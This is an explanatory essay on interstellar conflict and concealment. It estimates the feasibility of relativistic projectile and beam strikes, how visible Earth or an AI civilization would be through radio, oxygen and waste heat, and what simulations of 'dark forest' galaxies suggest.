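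An impact of that size might not kill everybody. The Chicxulub impact wiped out about three quarters of all species, but the ancestors of today's mammals and birds survived it. Some people with stored food might survive a similar impact, so an attacker that wanted to be sure of killing everyone would have to send more.

The projectile also has to survive the journey. With one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, each square metre of its front would hit about 0.8 grams of gas over 50 light-years. At this speed that gas would deliver as much energy as 100,000 tons of TNT, spread over half a century. A long thin rod would hit much less gas. Heavy atoms are rarer but do more damage each, according to *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016). Dust is harder to assess, because no laboratory can accelerate whole grains to such speeds. According to *Radiation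 conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), there is no theory of these collisions, so it is unclear whether a fast craft could do without a thick, heavy shield.

### Half a year's warning

A projectile launched from 50 light-years away at 99 per cent of light speed takes about 50.5 years to arrive. Light from the launch takes 50 years, so a defender that saw the launch would have about half a year to respond.

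Half a year of warning would give a defender with a powerful laser plenty of time. If the laser hit the projectile three months before impact, changing its sideways speed by less than one metre per second would make it miss the Earth. The projectile could steer back, but only until it ran out of fuel.

Unless the launch was seen, a defender would have very little warning. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect the heat of a large probe travelling at 12 per cent of light speed when it was 10 to 20 times as far away as the Sun, which would give 12 to 24 hours' notice. A projectile travelling at 99 per cent of light speed and first seen at the greater of those distances would arrive less than two minutes after its light. To make it miss Earth, a defender would have to push it sideways at more than 100 kilometres per second. A full day's warning would require a sensor to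 spot it from about 100 light-days away, more than 500 times the distance to Neptune. A small, cold projectile heading straight for us would also be hard to spot, partly because it would barely move against the stars behind it.

### Aiming at something last seen fifty years ago

At 50 light-years, the information an attacker has at launch is at least a century old when the strike lands. A planet's position is easy to predict over that century, but the projectile could still miss. Earth moves by its own diameter in about seven minutes, so a projectile whose average speed was off by three parts in ten million would arrive seven minutes early or late and miss. It would therefore need to steer, and could do so using fresher observations as it got closer.

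A beam of light can't change course after it is sent, but it arrives without warning. Its width at the target is roughly its wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror that sends it. For near-infrared light and a target 50 light-years away, a mirror about 40 kilometres wide would produce a spot about as wide as the Earth. If the beam carried one ten-millionth of the Sun's output, the side of the Earth facing it would receive about 220 times as much power as it gets from sunlight.

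The attacker would have to know the Sun's sideways speed relative to its own star to within about two millimetres per second. A beam ten times wider would allow ten times the error but need a hundred times the power, which is still only a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output. So an attacker that controlled even a small part of its star's energy could probably ruin a planet at this distance without a projectile, if it could build and aim the mirror.

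A free-flying habitat that can change course would be harder to hit than a planet. If it changed its velocity by ten metres per second just after the light that the attacker sees had left it, then a century later it could be anywhere within about 30 million kilometres of its predicted position. A beam wide enough to cover that whole region, and as intense as the one aimed at Earth, would need more than twice the Sun's entire output.

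The target may also have spread to other stars before the strike lands. Suppose the strike lands a century after the light that the attacker observed left the target's system. Ships that left just after that light, travelling at a tenth of light speed, could by then have reached any star within ten light-years. About ten star systems lie within that distance of the Sun.

### Probes that slow down

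Self-copying probes avoid the aiming problem, since a probe that stops in the target's system can detect what is there now. It can build weapons from local asteroids and stay to hunt survivors. Launching a tonne at a tenth of light speed also takes about 1,200 times less energy than launching it at 99 per cent.

But a probe has to brake, which can reveal it. In an online essay on war between galaxies, the AI researcher Millidge (2025) points out that a braking rocket fires its exhaust towards its destination, where everyone can see it. A craft that brakes by dragging on the thin gas of space heats that gas, which glows in all directions. The probe also has to carry its own fuel for braking, and it arrives alone at a place where its enemy has factories.

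A mature defender could watch for such arrivals. Humanity would do this badly, since astronomers are still finding near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across. Earth's survival is some evidence against such probes, as it is against the Berserkers, because an ancient hostile civilization could have stationed them here long before we had technology.

### Who else would notice

A single strike on a planet could be hard for other civilizations to see. If an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs released all its energy in one second, the planet's star would seem 0.3 to 15 per cent brighter for that second, and another civilization would have to be watching the star at that moment. A planet heated by a beam would glow about 200 times more brightly than before, and anyone already studying it would notice.

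The attacker's location is easier to hide in some attacks than others. A well-focused beam is almost invisible from the side. Objects moving extremely close to light speed may be detectable. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) calculates that they would scatter the faint microwave radiation that fills space and produce a recognisable signal. The paper considers speeds well above 99 per cent of light speed, where the effect is stronger.

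Destroying a civilization with thousands of scattered settlements would take far more shots and much more time than destroying one with a single settlement. Millidge expects a war between galaxies to last millions of years and to be visible across much of the universe. An attacker that fears punishment by witnesses therefore takes the greatest risk when it attacks the civilizations that are hardest to destroy.

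### Does distance favour the defender?

Millidge concludes that the defender has a strong advantage in a war between equally advanced civilizations in different galaxies. The attacker must throw mass across millions of light-years, while the defender needs only to push it off course. The attacker's information is also millions of years old. He advises defenders to keep everything moving on unpredictable paths and to hide spare factories that stay cold until needed, so that an attack would do little lasting damage.

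His essay contains some mistakes, and he warns readers that he is not a physicist. He thinks a mirror thousands of kilometres across could focus a beam on a region a few hundred kilometres wide in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. By the formula above, the mirror would have to be tens of millions of kilometres across. Correcting this supports his conclusion, because it makes an attack harder.

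Between neighbouring stars, Millidge thinks that attack and defence are "much more finely balanced", with a small advantage to the defence. Warning time and aiming error both grow in proportion to distance, and Andromeda is 50,000 times as far away as a neighbour at 50 light-years. A defender would have tens of thousands of years to deflect a projectile from another galaxy, but only months to deflect one from a neighbouring star, or minutes if it missed the launch. Millidge's estimate assumes two equal, prepared civilizations, and he accepts that an attacker could cripple a young civilization with far fewer resources.

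The podcast host Rob Wiblin draws the same distinction in a 2026 video about Millidge's essay. He says a mature, scattered civilization would be very hard to wipe out, but humanity is at its most vulnerable now, while everyone lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. Smith's remark that the galaxy's most advanced civilizations can kill whatever they can see is plausible for planets, but much less so for habitats that have moved since anyone saw them.

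Korhonen notes that old information hampers a first strike more than it hampers retaliation. Survivors only have to hurt the attacker, and decades-old information is good enough to hit a planet. A civilization that stays on its home world is badly placed to attack one that has spread, because the survivors would know where to aim.

Military writers also disagree about whether attack or defence is stronger in orbit around the Earth. An article in The Space Review uses the theories of Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian strategist, to argue that defence is stronger. We can learn little about war between stars from that debate, because satellites are minutes away and both sides can watch them continuously.

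### Civilizations that live close to the speed of light

Moving fast can make a target more fragile. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Chris Reiss and Justin Feng, October 2025) describes a civilization whose members live on vessels that reach a Lorentz factor (γ) of 10,000. A vessel accelerating at about Earth gravity would reach that speed after ten years of onboard time and about 10,000 light-years of travel. It would then slow down and meet other vessels at an agreed station. Passengers could cross the galaxy in a century of their own time, and the output of one star could power tens of thousands of vessels.

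At that speed, a 100-kilogram rock floating in space would hit a vessel with about 9 × 10²² joules. Reiss and Feng compare this to the dinosaur-killing impact. It is only about a fourteenth of Durand-Manterola and Cordero-Tercero's lowest estimate of that impact's energy, but still far more than enough to destroy the vessel. An attacker could leave rocks along the route without accelerating them to high speed, because the vessel's own motion would supply the energy.

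The vessel could hardly dodge an attack. With its sideways acceleration limited to ten metres per second squared, it could shift its path by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year of the galaxy's time. But the attacker would have almost no warning of its approach, because light that left the vessel a light-year away would arrive only 0.15 seconds before the vessel. The attacker would have to know the route in advance, so Reiss and Feng suggest that vessels take unpredictable routes. The meeting stations would still be a weakness, because an attacker that learned the timetable would know where to find many vessels at once.

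New enemies would also appear quickly from the passengers' point of view. Humanity took about 10,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes. Less than a year would pass in that time on a vessel heading towards Earth at a γ of 10,000. A neighbour that was harmless at the start of the voyage could therefore have weapons within a year of the passengers' time.

The motive Reiss and Feng see for hiding or striking first comes from how these civilizations travel, so it doesn't apply to one that lives in slow habitats and sends only machines between the stars. The limit on dodging also depends on how much acceleration human bodies can withstand. Vessels without people might withstand a thousand times as much, and could then shift their paths a thousand times as far.

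### Strike success against Earth and against a spread-out AI civilization

For present-day Earth, q depends almost entirely on the attacker's technology. We probably couldn't see a fast projectile in time, we have nothing that could deflect it, and we can't block a beam. If the attacker can deliver the energies above, q is close to 1 for destroying our ability to respond and somewhat lower for killing every human. If dust or engineering problems make such weapons impossible, q is close to zero. We don't know which is true, but the attacker would, so a middling estimate such as 0.5 reflects our ignorance rather than the odds as the attacker sees them.

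An AI civilization with many settlements would be hard to eliminate because an attacker would have to find and destroy all of them. If there are N settlements and each strike independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that none survives is p^N. With p at 0.99, that chance is about 90 per cent for 10 settlements, 37 per cent for 100 and less than 1 per cent for 500.

The outcomes at different settlements may not be independent. An attacker that already had probes in every system might find them all, while one hiding method it didn't know about might work everywhere. So the formula can't give an exact value for q, the chance that an attack succeeds, but q is probably low for a prepared civilization with hundreds of settlements, unless the attacker is far more powerful. When q is low, waiting is the safer choice in the two-player game.

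An AI civilization in its first century would be in a situation much closer to Earth's, because even a very fast industrial expansion would leave most of its machines around one star. It might also prefer to keep them there. Millidge notes that dense clusters of computers can support larger and faster minds because signals have less far to travel between their parts. Light crosses Earth's orbit in about 17 minutes but takes more than four years to travel from the Sun to the next nearest star. An AI that scattered its hardware among the stars would survive more attacks, but it could no longer think as a single fast mind.

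## What makes a planet or an AI civilization visible, and whether it can hide

Neither Earth nor an AI civilization in its first century can hide just by not sending messages, because a living planet and a working industry both give off light, radio waves or heat.

### Detectability as a rate

A planet's visibility is a matter of degree, and a useful measure of it is the chance per year that a particular observer notices a particular signal. That chance depends on how strong the signal is, how often it points at the observer, how far away the observer is, which instruments the observer has, and how often it uses them.

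The chance that a signal is noticed grows with the number of observers in range. Suppose a signal is so faint that each observer would notice it only once in a million years on average. With a thousand observers in range, the chance that at least one notices is about one in a thousand per year, which gives the civilization an even chance of staying hidden for about 700 years.

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, worked out how far from Earth a civilization with instruments like ours would notice each of our technologies. For radio signals the distance d comes from

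d² = P/(4π·s·E) × √(t/B).

The symbols are:

- P is the power the transmitter would need if it broadcast equally in all directions and looked as strong as it does to someone in its beam.
- s is how far the signal must stand out from the noise. Sheikh and colleagues require a factor of five.
- E is the noise of the receiver, which is lower for larger dishes.
- t is the observing time.
- B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the signal occupies.

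Quadrupling a transmitter's power doubles the distance from which it can be detected. Observing for 16 times as long also doubles that distance. Spreading the signal over a band 10,000 times as wide cuts the distance to a tenth. A weak transmitter that sends a pure tone can therefore be easier to detect than a strong one that uses a wide band to send a lot of information.

### Two billion years of oxygen

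Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for about two billion years, and light crosses the galaxy in about 100,000 years, so anyone in the galaxy with a good enough telescope could have detected the oxygen long ago.

NASA is planning the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope with a mirror about six metres wide, to look for gases such as oxygen on about 25 planets that might support life. To find that many, it will have to search stars some tens of light-years away, so a similar telescope could detect Earth's oxygen from roughly that distance. A mirror ten times as wide could study the same planet from about ten times as far away, so one about a kilometre wide might work at ten thousand light-years, if it could be built.

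An observer at about one star in 215 could see Earth pass in front of the Sun. This transit happens once a year, lasts up to 13 hours and dims the Sun by less than one part in ten thousand. The observer could calculate Earth's size from the dimming and identify gases in its atmosphere from the sunlight that filters through the atmosphere's edge.

Oxygen in a planet's atmosphere suggests that the planet may have life, though lifeless processes can also produce it. It doesn't show that the planet has technology, so a hunter looking only for technology would need other signs.

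### Radio, pollution and light

Most of the distances in this table are Sheikh and colleagues' figures for instruments like ours.

| Signal | Greatest distance (light-years) | Who could notice it | Can people switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 | Only someone in the beam | At once |
| Airport radar | 200 (preliminary) | Observers in most directions | Only by replacing it |
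| Radio links to spacecraft | 23 to 65 | Only someone in the beam | Yes, by using lasers |
| Oxygen | Some tens | Anyone | No |
| Lasers aimed at spacecraft | 5.9 | Only someone in the beam | At once |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 5.7 | Anyone | Within days of ending combustion |
| Mobile phone masts | 4 | Observers in most directions | At once |
| City lights | 0.04 | Anyone | At once |

Planetary radar, which astronomers use to study asteroids and planets, has by far the longest range, but an observer would have to be very lucky to catch it. According to *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011), the Arecibo radar's beam covered about a hundred-thousandth of the sky, and the radar spent only about an hour a year in its most noticeable mode. A particular star therefore had about a one-in-a-billion chance of being in the beam at a given moment,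 and the chance was probably lower because the real beam was probably narrower. In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026), a radar user reports sending such signals for a little over 85 hours in about twenty years, or about 0.05% of the time. The strongest of these transmitters was lost when the Arecibo telescope collapsed in 2020.

Radio links to spacecraft are much more regular. In *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (2025), Fan, Wright and Lazio mapped twenty years of schedules for the dishes NASA uses to talk to its distant probes. The beams covered about 15 per cent of the sky, mostly along the plane in which the planets orbit. Observers who can see Earth cross the Sun are also in that plane, so they were in a beam about twenty times as often as the average observer.

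The pattern is strongest for Mars. Someone listening when Earth and Mars were aligned from their position would have had a 77 per cent chance of catching a transmission. Fan and colleagues calculate that this is 400,000 times the chance for a random observer at a random time, which is about two in a million.

They also estimate that a typical link is noticeable from 23 light-years, compared with Sheikh and colleagues' 65. The estimates assume different receivers and signals, but the larger one may still be far too low. Sheikh and colleagues assume that a 70-metre dish concentrates its power about 2,400 times, whereas Fan and colleagues give about 21 million times for a dish of the same size at a higher frequency. Using Fan and colleagues' figure, adjusted for the difference in frequency, would raise the 65 light-years to between 1,000 and 2,000.

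The estimate for airport radar is the least settled. The Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025) describes simulations in which radar at the world's airports emits a combined 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, enough for a telescope like the one at Green Bank, West Virginia, to detect from 200 light-years away. Military radar adds a signal that sweeps like a lighthouse beam. But Sheikh and colleagues rank aircraft radar below the links to spacecraft, and the simulations' full results were still unpublished in May 2026.

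### A quieter kind of leak

Television used to be one of Earth's most noticeable sources of radio leakage, but cable and the internet now carry much of it. *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023) no longer counts television as a major contributor. Millions of weak transmitters have replaced a few strong ones, and each spreads its signal over a wide band. Sheikh and colleagues estimate that phone masts are detectable from four light-years away, just short of the distance to the nearest star.

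Garrett (2026), in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, argues that this kind of leakage is detectable but easy to overlook. Most searches look for narrow tones and would discard the combined signal of a planet's transmitters as noise. A search for this combined signal could add up a thousand hours of data because, unlike a narrow tone, the signal doesn't drift out of its channel as the planet moves. Garrett estimates that the planned Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope, could then detect a civilization with about a thousand times our leakage from roughly 330 light-years away. Since range grows with the square root of power, the same observation would detect today's Earth from about ten light-years away.

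*Costs and Difficulties* rejected an earlier claim of this kind because Earth's transmitters don't run continuously, so long observations gain less than the calculation assumes. That objection is weaker against Garrett's version, in which many millions of transmitters overlap and their total output stays fairly steady. The assumption that leakage grows in proportion to energy use is more doubtful, because an AI civilization could send most of its data through cables or narrow laser beams.

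Lasers would already help us hide. The beam of NASA's experimental laser link to distant spacecraft covers about 1/270 as much sky as NASA's narrowest radio beam, and an observer would have to be within about six light-years to notice the laser.

Nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from burning fuel, would be noticeable only from Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Even that estimate assumes a cloudless sky and pollution at its 1980 level, the worst on record. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, have almost no natural source and stay in the air for decades or longer, so they can outlast the industry that made them.

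Switching off a transmitter stops only future signals. Signals that the Arecibo radar sent fifty years ago will still reach stars a thousand light-years away in about 950 years.

### All power ends as heat

An AI civilization could do without broadcasting, airports and street lights, but it would still produce waste heat. The electricity a computer uses warms the chip, a lamp's light warms the walls, and friction turns the energy of moving machines into heat.

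The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that advanced civilizations might surround their stars with collectors, and that astronomers could look for the heat. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, points out that the structure must eventually radiate all the energy it receives, including the part it puts to use. It could store some of that energy, but not for long. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, puts the limit for chemical storage at about one electronvolt per atom. At that limit, a battery with the mass of the Earth would hold about fifteen hours of the Sun's output.

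To see what distance changes, imagine a complete shell around the Sun that absorbs all its light and radiates the heat outwards. Its temperature is

T = (L/(4πR²σ))^(1/4),

where L is the Sun's output, 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, R is the radius of the shell and σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre of the shell has to shed about 1,360 watts. That requires a temperature of 394 kelvin, or 121 °C, and the shell glows most brightly in infrared light with a wavelength of about 7 micrometres.

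A shell 60 times as wide has 3,600 times the area, so each square metre radiates only 0.38 watts and the temperature falls to 51 kelvin, or −222 °C. Its glow peaks at about 57 micrometres, so a search limited to warm shells would miss it. But the total power is still 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, so, as Garrett notes, the colder shell is larger but not fainter.

A civilization that captured only part of the Sun's light would still stand out. If it used a thousandth of the light and gave off the heat at 394 kelvin, the Sun would look about a third brighter than normal at a wavelength of 10 micrometres. If it gave off the same heat at 51 kelvin, the heat would be about 260 times as bright as the Sun at 100 micrometres, because the Sun is faint at that wavelength. Moving farther from the Sun, where the heat can be given off at a lower temperature, would make the civilization easier to see with the right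 telescope.

### When the heat starts to show

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much power from sunlight and radiates it as heat, so our waste heat is too faint to distinguish from the planet's own heat.

Garrett calculates that existing surveys of nearby stars could reveal cold machinery giving off about 10²⁰ watts, five million times what humanity uses. If our energy use grew one per cent a year, we would reach that level in about 1,500 years. An AI civilization that started from our current energy use and grew it ten per cent a year would take about 160 years.

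The simplest way to hide is to stop growing before then. A cap of 10²⁰ watts would allow a civilization a great deal of energy by our standards, but only about one four-millionth of the Sun's output. It would hide the civilization only from telescopes like ours. If the observer's telescopes were a hundred times as sensitive, the cap would have to be a hundred times lower, and the civilization growing at ten per cent a year would reach it 48 years sooner.

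Dust provides some cover, because many stars have discs of cold dust that glow at wavelengths similar to those of a civilization's radiators. Garrett needs six tests to tell a machine from a natural source. A civilization that knew which tests its neighbours used could try to make its radiators look like dust, but it would have to guess which tests a more advanced astronomer might use.

### Does moving outwards help?

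Computing in the cold can save energy as well as help a civilization hide. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T gives off at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer working near this limit can do thirty times as much at 10 kelvin as at 300 with the same energy. A civilization that didn't want to compute more than it does now could move outwards to somewhere colder and give off a thirtieth of the heat, which would make it harder to find.

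If the civilization used the energy it saved for more computing, it would be as bright as before. Running cold also requires enormous radiators. Radiating one watt at 12 kelvin takes about 425 square metres, compared with about a thousandth of a square metre at room temperature. Radiating 10²⁰ watts at 12 kelvin would take some 80 million times the Earth's surface area.

Wright argues that this is a poor use of material. A shell's computing capacity grows only with the fourth root of its mass, so doubling it takes sixteen times as much material. The 51-kelvin shell in the example could do roughly eight times as much computing as the 394-kelvin one, but at the same thickness it would need 3,600 times the material. A civilization short of material would therefore build small, hot shells close to its star. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*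 (2014) also predicts waste heat nearer to 300 kelvin, because each further drop in temperature yields less and is harder to engineer.

Garrett accepts Wright's calculations but thinks that a long-lived civilization would run short of energy before material. Nobody can settle this without knowing the civilization's goals. Spreading out would also slow its thinking, since light takes almost 17 hours to cross the larger shell.

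### Sending the heat where nobody is looking

A civilization might instead aim its heat at an empty part of the sky, but sending the same heat into a narrower cone requires a larger radiating surface. This is because mirrors cannot make a glowing surface look brighter than it is, a rule physicists call the conservation of etendue. If the cone's edge is at an angle θ to its axis, the surface must be 1/sin²θ times as large, which is about 33 times for an angle of 10 degrees.

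The cone would cover less than one per cent of the sky. If it pointed straight out of the galaxy's disc, it might contain a few million of the galaxy's hundred billion or more stars. To anyone inside it, the heat would look up to about 130 times as bright as if it went out in all directions, and they could notice it from about eleven times as far away. Sending heat out this way would make sense only for a civilization that was fairly sure no one was in the cone.

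*Sunscreen* (2018) notes that aiming starlight with mirrors is easier than aiming the waste heat of a whole Dyson sphere. A civilization could also turn captured sunlight into a laser beam and send it into space, but that energy would do no work at home, so it could simply let the sunlight pass instead.

### Masking a transit

In *A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets*, Kipping and Teachey (2016) propose a way to hide a planet from astronomers who find planets by watching for dips in starlight. While Earth crosses the Sun as seen from a particular star, a laser on Earth's night side would shine towards that star and replace the light Earth blocks.

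With a transmitter ten metres wide, the power needed for each star is modest:

- To defeat a telescope like Kepler, which measured only total brightness, takes about 30 megawatts at peak, for around ten hours a year.
- To defeat an instrument that splits light into colours takes about 250 megawatts, shared among some 6,000 lasers to match the James Webb telescope's main spectrograph.
- To hide only the oxygen and ozone takes about 160 kilowatts.

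Observers near perhaps 75 stars within a hundred light-years could see Earth cross the Sun, so masking these crossings from all of them would take less power, averaged over a year, than a small town uses.

We would have to know where to aim the beam. At a star 33 light-years away, it would be less than a fifth as wide as the distance between the Earth and the Sun. If we didn't know where in that system the observer was, we would have to widen the beam to cover a whole planetary orbit, which would take several gigawatts. Any telescope outside the beam would still see the dip.

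Other methods of finding planets would reveal the masked planet. The Earth's gravity makes the Sun wobble slightly, and an astronomer who detected the wobble but no dip might suspect a deception. Kipping and Teachey think that hiding only the oxygen is the best option, because the planet would look lifeless and the measurements would agree. A telescope that photographed the planet directly would still find the oxygen. A single-colour laser beam that worked against Kepler would also be obvious to anyone who split the light into a spectrum. It would show them that the planet has a technological civilization, when otherwise they would know only that it might have life. Kipping and Teachey conclude that the technique is probably better for attracting attention than for avoiding it.

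### Waiting for a colder universe

Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that advanced civilizations might be dormant, waiting for the universe to cool. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer dormancy of some animals. The universe's background radiation, now at 2.7 kelvin, cools as the universe expands, and by Landauer's principle the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. A civilization that saved its energy for more than a trillion years could therefore do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with it.

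Sleeping civilizations would explain a quiet sky even if none of them were afraid. A sleeping civilization would give off little heat, so it would be fairly well hidden, but it would do almost nothing while it slept. It would still need machines to guard its stores, and Garrett points out that these would be working and giving off heat now. If it wanted to stop its stars from burning up their fuel, it would have to dismantle them, which would be hard to hide.

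Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the expected gain from sleeping rests on a mistake about the physics of computation. The universe today contains large systems that are far from equilibrium, and a civilization can transfer its disorder to them instead of releasing heat for each bit it erases. If they are right, computing now need not waste more energy than computing later, and the main reason to sleep disappears. A civilization afraid of others might still sleep to avoid notice, but it couldn't respond quickly if it were found.

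### Outrunning the news

A civilization that can't hide its growth might try to spread so fast that others learn about it too late. If its frontier moves at a fraction v of the speed of light, an observer d light-years away gets d(1/v − 1) years of warning. At any given time, the settlers have already reached a share v³ of the volume of space that news of the expansion has reached.

| Speed of the frontier (share of light speed) | Warning at 100 light-years | Share of the informed region already settled |
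|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 years | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 100 years | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 11 years | 73% |
| 0.99 | 1 year | 97% |

A civilization expanding at 99 per cent of light speed has already reached almost everyone who could know about its expansion. But settlers have to stop and build. If their ships travel at that speed in hops of ten light-years, and they spend ten years at each star before launching again, the frontier advances at only about half the speed of light.

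A civilization that was visible for a century before its first launch gives every observer an extra century of warning, however fast it later expands. Spreading shortens the time others have to react, but it also makes the civilization far brighter to everyone the frontier hasn't reached.

### Who can be fooled, and for how long

Distance hides a young civilization without any effort on its part. If an AI civilization grows at ten per cent a year and limits its radio leaks, its heat becomes noticeable to telescopes like ours after about 160 years. An observer 500 light-years away learns of it 500 years after that, and a strike takes at least another 500 years to arrive. The civilization therefore has more than a thousand years to spread or prepare. If the observer is 50 light-years away, it has about 260 years, or about a century if it leaks strong radio signals from the start.

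It can't count on this much time against a neighbour with better telescopes. An observer 50 light-years away would need a mirror about eight kilometres wide to see our city lights, if we scale up Sheikh and colleagues' estimate. It would need a mirror only about fifty metres wide to detect nitrogen dioxide at its 1980 level. The beam weapon in the previous section needs a mirror about 40 kilometres wide to ruin a planet at the same distance, so a neighbour that can build one can probably see our cities already, unless it hasn't looked since we lit them.

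A civilization that stays small, sends its data by cable and keeps its heat below its planet's own glow can hide its technology for a long time from weak or distant observers, which are also the ones least able to hurt it. It can't hide the planet's oxygen from anyone with a good telescope, and it can't hide much from a probe already in its system. A strong neighbour that finds the oxygen can keep checking the planet, and each check is another chance to notice the civilization.

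## What simulations and the empty sky say about hidden hunters

How a civilization should treat a neighbour depends partly on what most other civilizations do. Nobody can observe them, but programmers can simulate populations of civilizations and see which behaviours spread. The results follow from the rules the programmers choose.

### Two simulated forests

The first simulation in *Dark Forest Theory* places a hundred civilizations at random on a map without edges. Each inherits its behaviour: it either broadcasts or hides, and either strikes what it detects or leaves it alone. A tenth are hostile and always strike. Detection and weapons are limited by the speed of light, and strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time. A failed strike provokes a reply, and any strike may reveal the attacker to everyone else. When a civilization dies, a near-copy of a survivor replaces it, and survivors with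 more peaceful contacts are more likely to be copied.

In all twelve runs, broadcasting fell from 70 per cent of civilizations to at most 5 per cent. Attacking also fell, to at most 2 per cent, although striking is the risk-dominant choice between two civilizations at these settings. Attacking declined because civilizations in the simulation usually find neighbours that haven't found them, so a strike mostly removes something that posed no immediate danger, while a failed strike puts the attacker at risk.

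Attacking persisted only when 30 per cent of civilizations were hostile, strikes worked 95 per cent of the time and no other civilization could see the strikes. Even then it was unstable. In eleven of the twelve runs, between 15 and 85 per cent of the non-hostile civilizations were attackers, and attackers were a majority of them in only four runs. When there were no hostile civilizations and contact offered enough to gain, most civilizations kept broadcasting.

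In the second simulation, civilizations reason about what to do instead of inheriting habits. They arise at random times and places, start small and grow on resources they share with their neighbours. Larger civilizations are easier to find and more likely to win a fight, and occasionally a civilization's capability jumps fivefold. Each civilization keeps track of how many of the others it has found were later destroyed and uses this to estimate how dangerous the galaxy is. It then uses Ou's formulas to decide whether to hide and whether to strike.

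Non-hostile civilizations struck 68 per cent of the neighbours they found that were at least five times smaller, 60 per cent of those two to five times smaller, 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. Overall they struck a median of 36 per cent of what they found. Changing one setting at a time gave these results:

| Change to the simulation | Share of finds that non-hostile civilizations strike |
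|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| No hostile civilizations | 37% |
| No sudden jumps in capability | 18% |
| Strikes easier for others to see | 14% |
| Civilizations never update their beliefs | 14% |
| Launching a strike 100 times as costly | 1% |
| All civilizations equal, with no growth | 0% |

Removing the hostile civilizations made no real difference, because strong civilizations were attacking weak ones as a precaution. By default, launching a strike is only a two-thousandth as bad for the attacker as extinction. When this penalty was raised to a twentieth, attacks almost stopped. The simulated massacres therefore depend on civilizations caring very little about killing, which would not be true of a civilization run by an aligned superintelligence.

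Newcomers in the simulation start out believing that almost nobody strikes, so they broadcast, and only 13 per cent of them survive for 100 steps. Most die before they find anyone. The survivors have seen others destroyed, and only about a tenth of them broadcast. Humanity is in the newcomers' position, since it has seen no strikes and leaks signals, but a young civilization in a peaceful galaxy would also have seen no strikes.

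Both simulations favour silence partly because they are built so that hiding works and contact brings limited benefits. They also leave out alliances and settlement of other stars. Ou describes them as illustrations, not evidence about the universe.

### Settlers, observers and language models

Tan's *When does a Dark Forest emerge?* (September 2026) also models a changing population. According to Dam, civilizations enter and leave it, and an attack makes observers more hostile by a fixed rule. Witnesses may punish an attacker, but the prospect of punishment never deters it because it considers only its target. The model can therefore show how such attackers fare when others are watching, but not whether witnesses would deter attackers that took them into account.

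Small civilizations can also survive by being overlooked. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) simulates a galaxy of 200 habitable planets. Each inhabited planet has a population, an environment and a level of technology that affect one another. Once population and technology are high enough, the planet sends settlers to its nearest neighbour. If that planet is inhabited, the two sides fight.

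The fighting follows Frederick Lanchester's equations for modelling battles. Each side loses people at a rate proportional to the other side's size multiplied by its effectiveness, so a force's strength is proportional to its effectiveness times the square of its size. A force of 2,000 with an effectiveness of 0.3 beats a force of 3,000 with an effectiveness of 0.1, because 0.3 × 2,000² is 1.2 million and 0.1 × 3,000² is 0.9 million.

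With two civilizations, the simulations ended in one of three ways:

- Two that began at about the same time each took roughly half the galaxy.
- An older one wiped out a younger one.
- An older one left a younger one alive on a few planets.

The third outcome surprised Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, who take it as support for the zoo hypothesis. But the older civilization left the younger one alone because its colonies had used up their limited number of settlement attempts or had no suitable planets nearby, not because it chose to. The model also has no telescopes, hiding or long-range weapons, so the gaps protect small civilizations only from settlers. ESA's *Investigating Fermi paradox* (2025) notes that other simulations produce populated clusters beside empty regions under certain assumptions. We could therefore live in an empty region of an inhabited galaxy without anyone hiding from us.

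*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024) uses language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play the civilizations. Each chooses whether to hide, fight or collaborate. The study varies their moral outlooks and delays their information about one another, as the distance between stars would. This allows for a wider range of motives than a formula does, but language models learn from human writing, including a great deal of science fiction about first contact. Their choices may therefore reflect how people imagine aliens, and are weak evidence of how real aliens would behave.

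### Selection without choice

Civilizations might be quiet without choosing to be. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that inhabited planets are valuable to other species but hard to find unless their inhabitants advertise them. If predators destroy or take over the conspicuous ones, the survivors will mostly be inconspicuous, whether because they hid on purpose, lacked the curiosity to explore, or live in a form that nobody recognises as life.

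Successful species on Earth don't generally live in hiding. Kent replies that inhabited planets, unlike most habitats on Earth, are far apart and may be very hard to find.

Kent also recognizes a problem with his idea, since a predator gives itself away by attacking. If a noisy species suddenly goes quiet, observers can guess that a predator attacked it. The predator could make it look as if its victim had destroyed itself, but several apparent suicides in one region would look suspicious. If the fear of being noticed deterred every predator, noisy species would be safe again. He therefore expects a mixture of bold and cautious species, in which conspicuous ones are rare but not absent.

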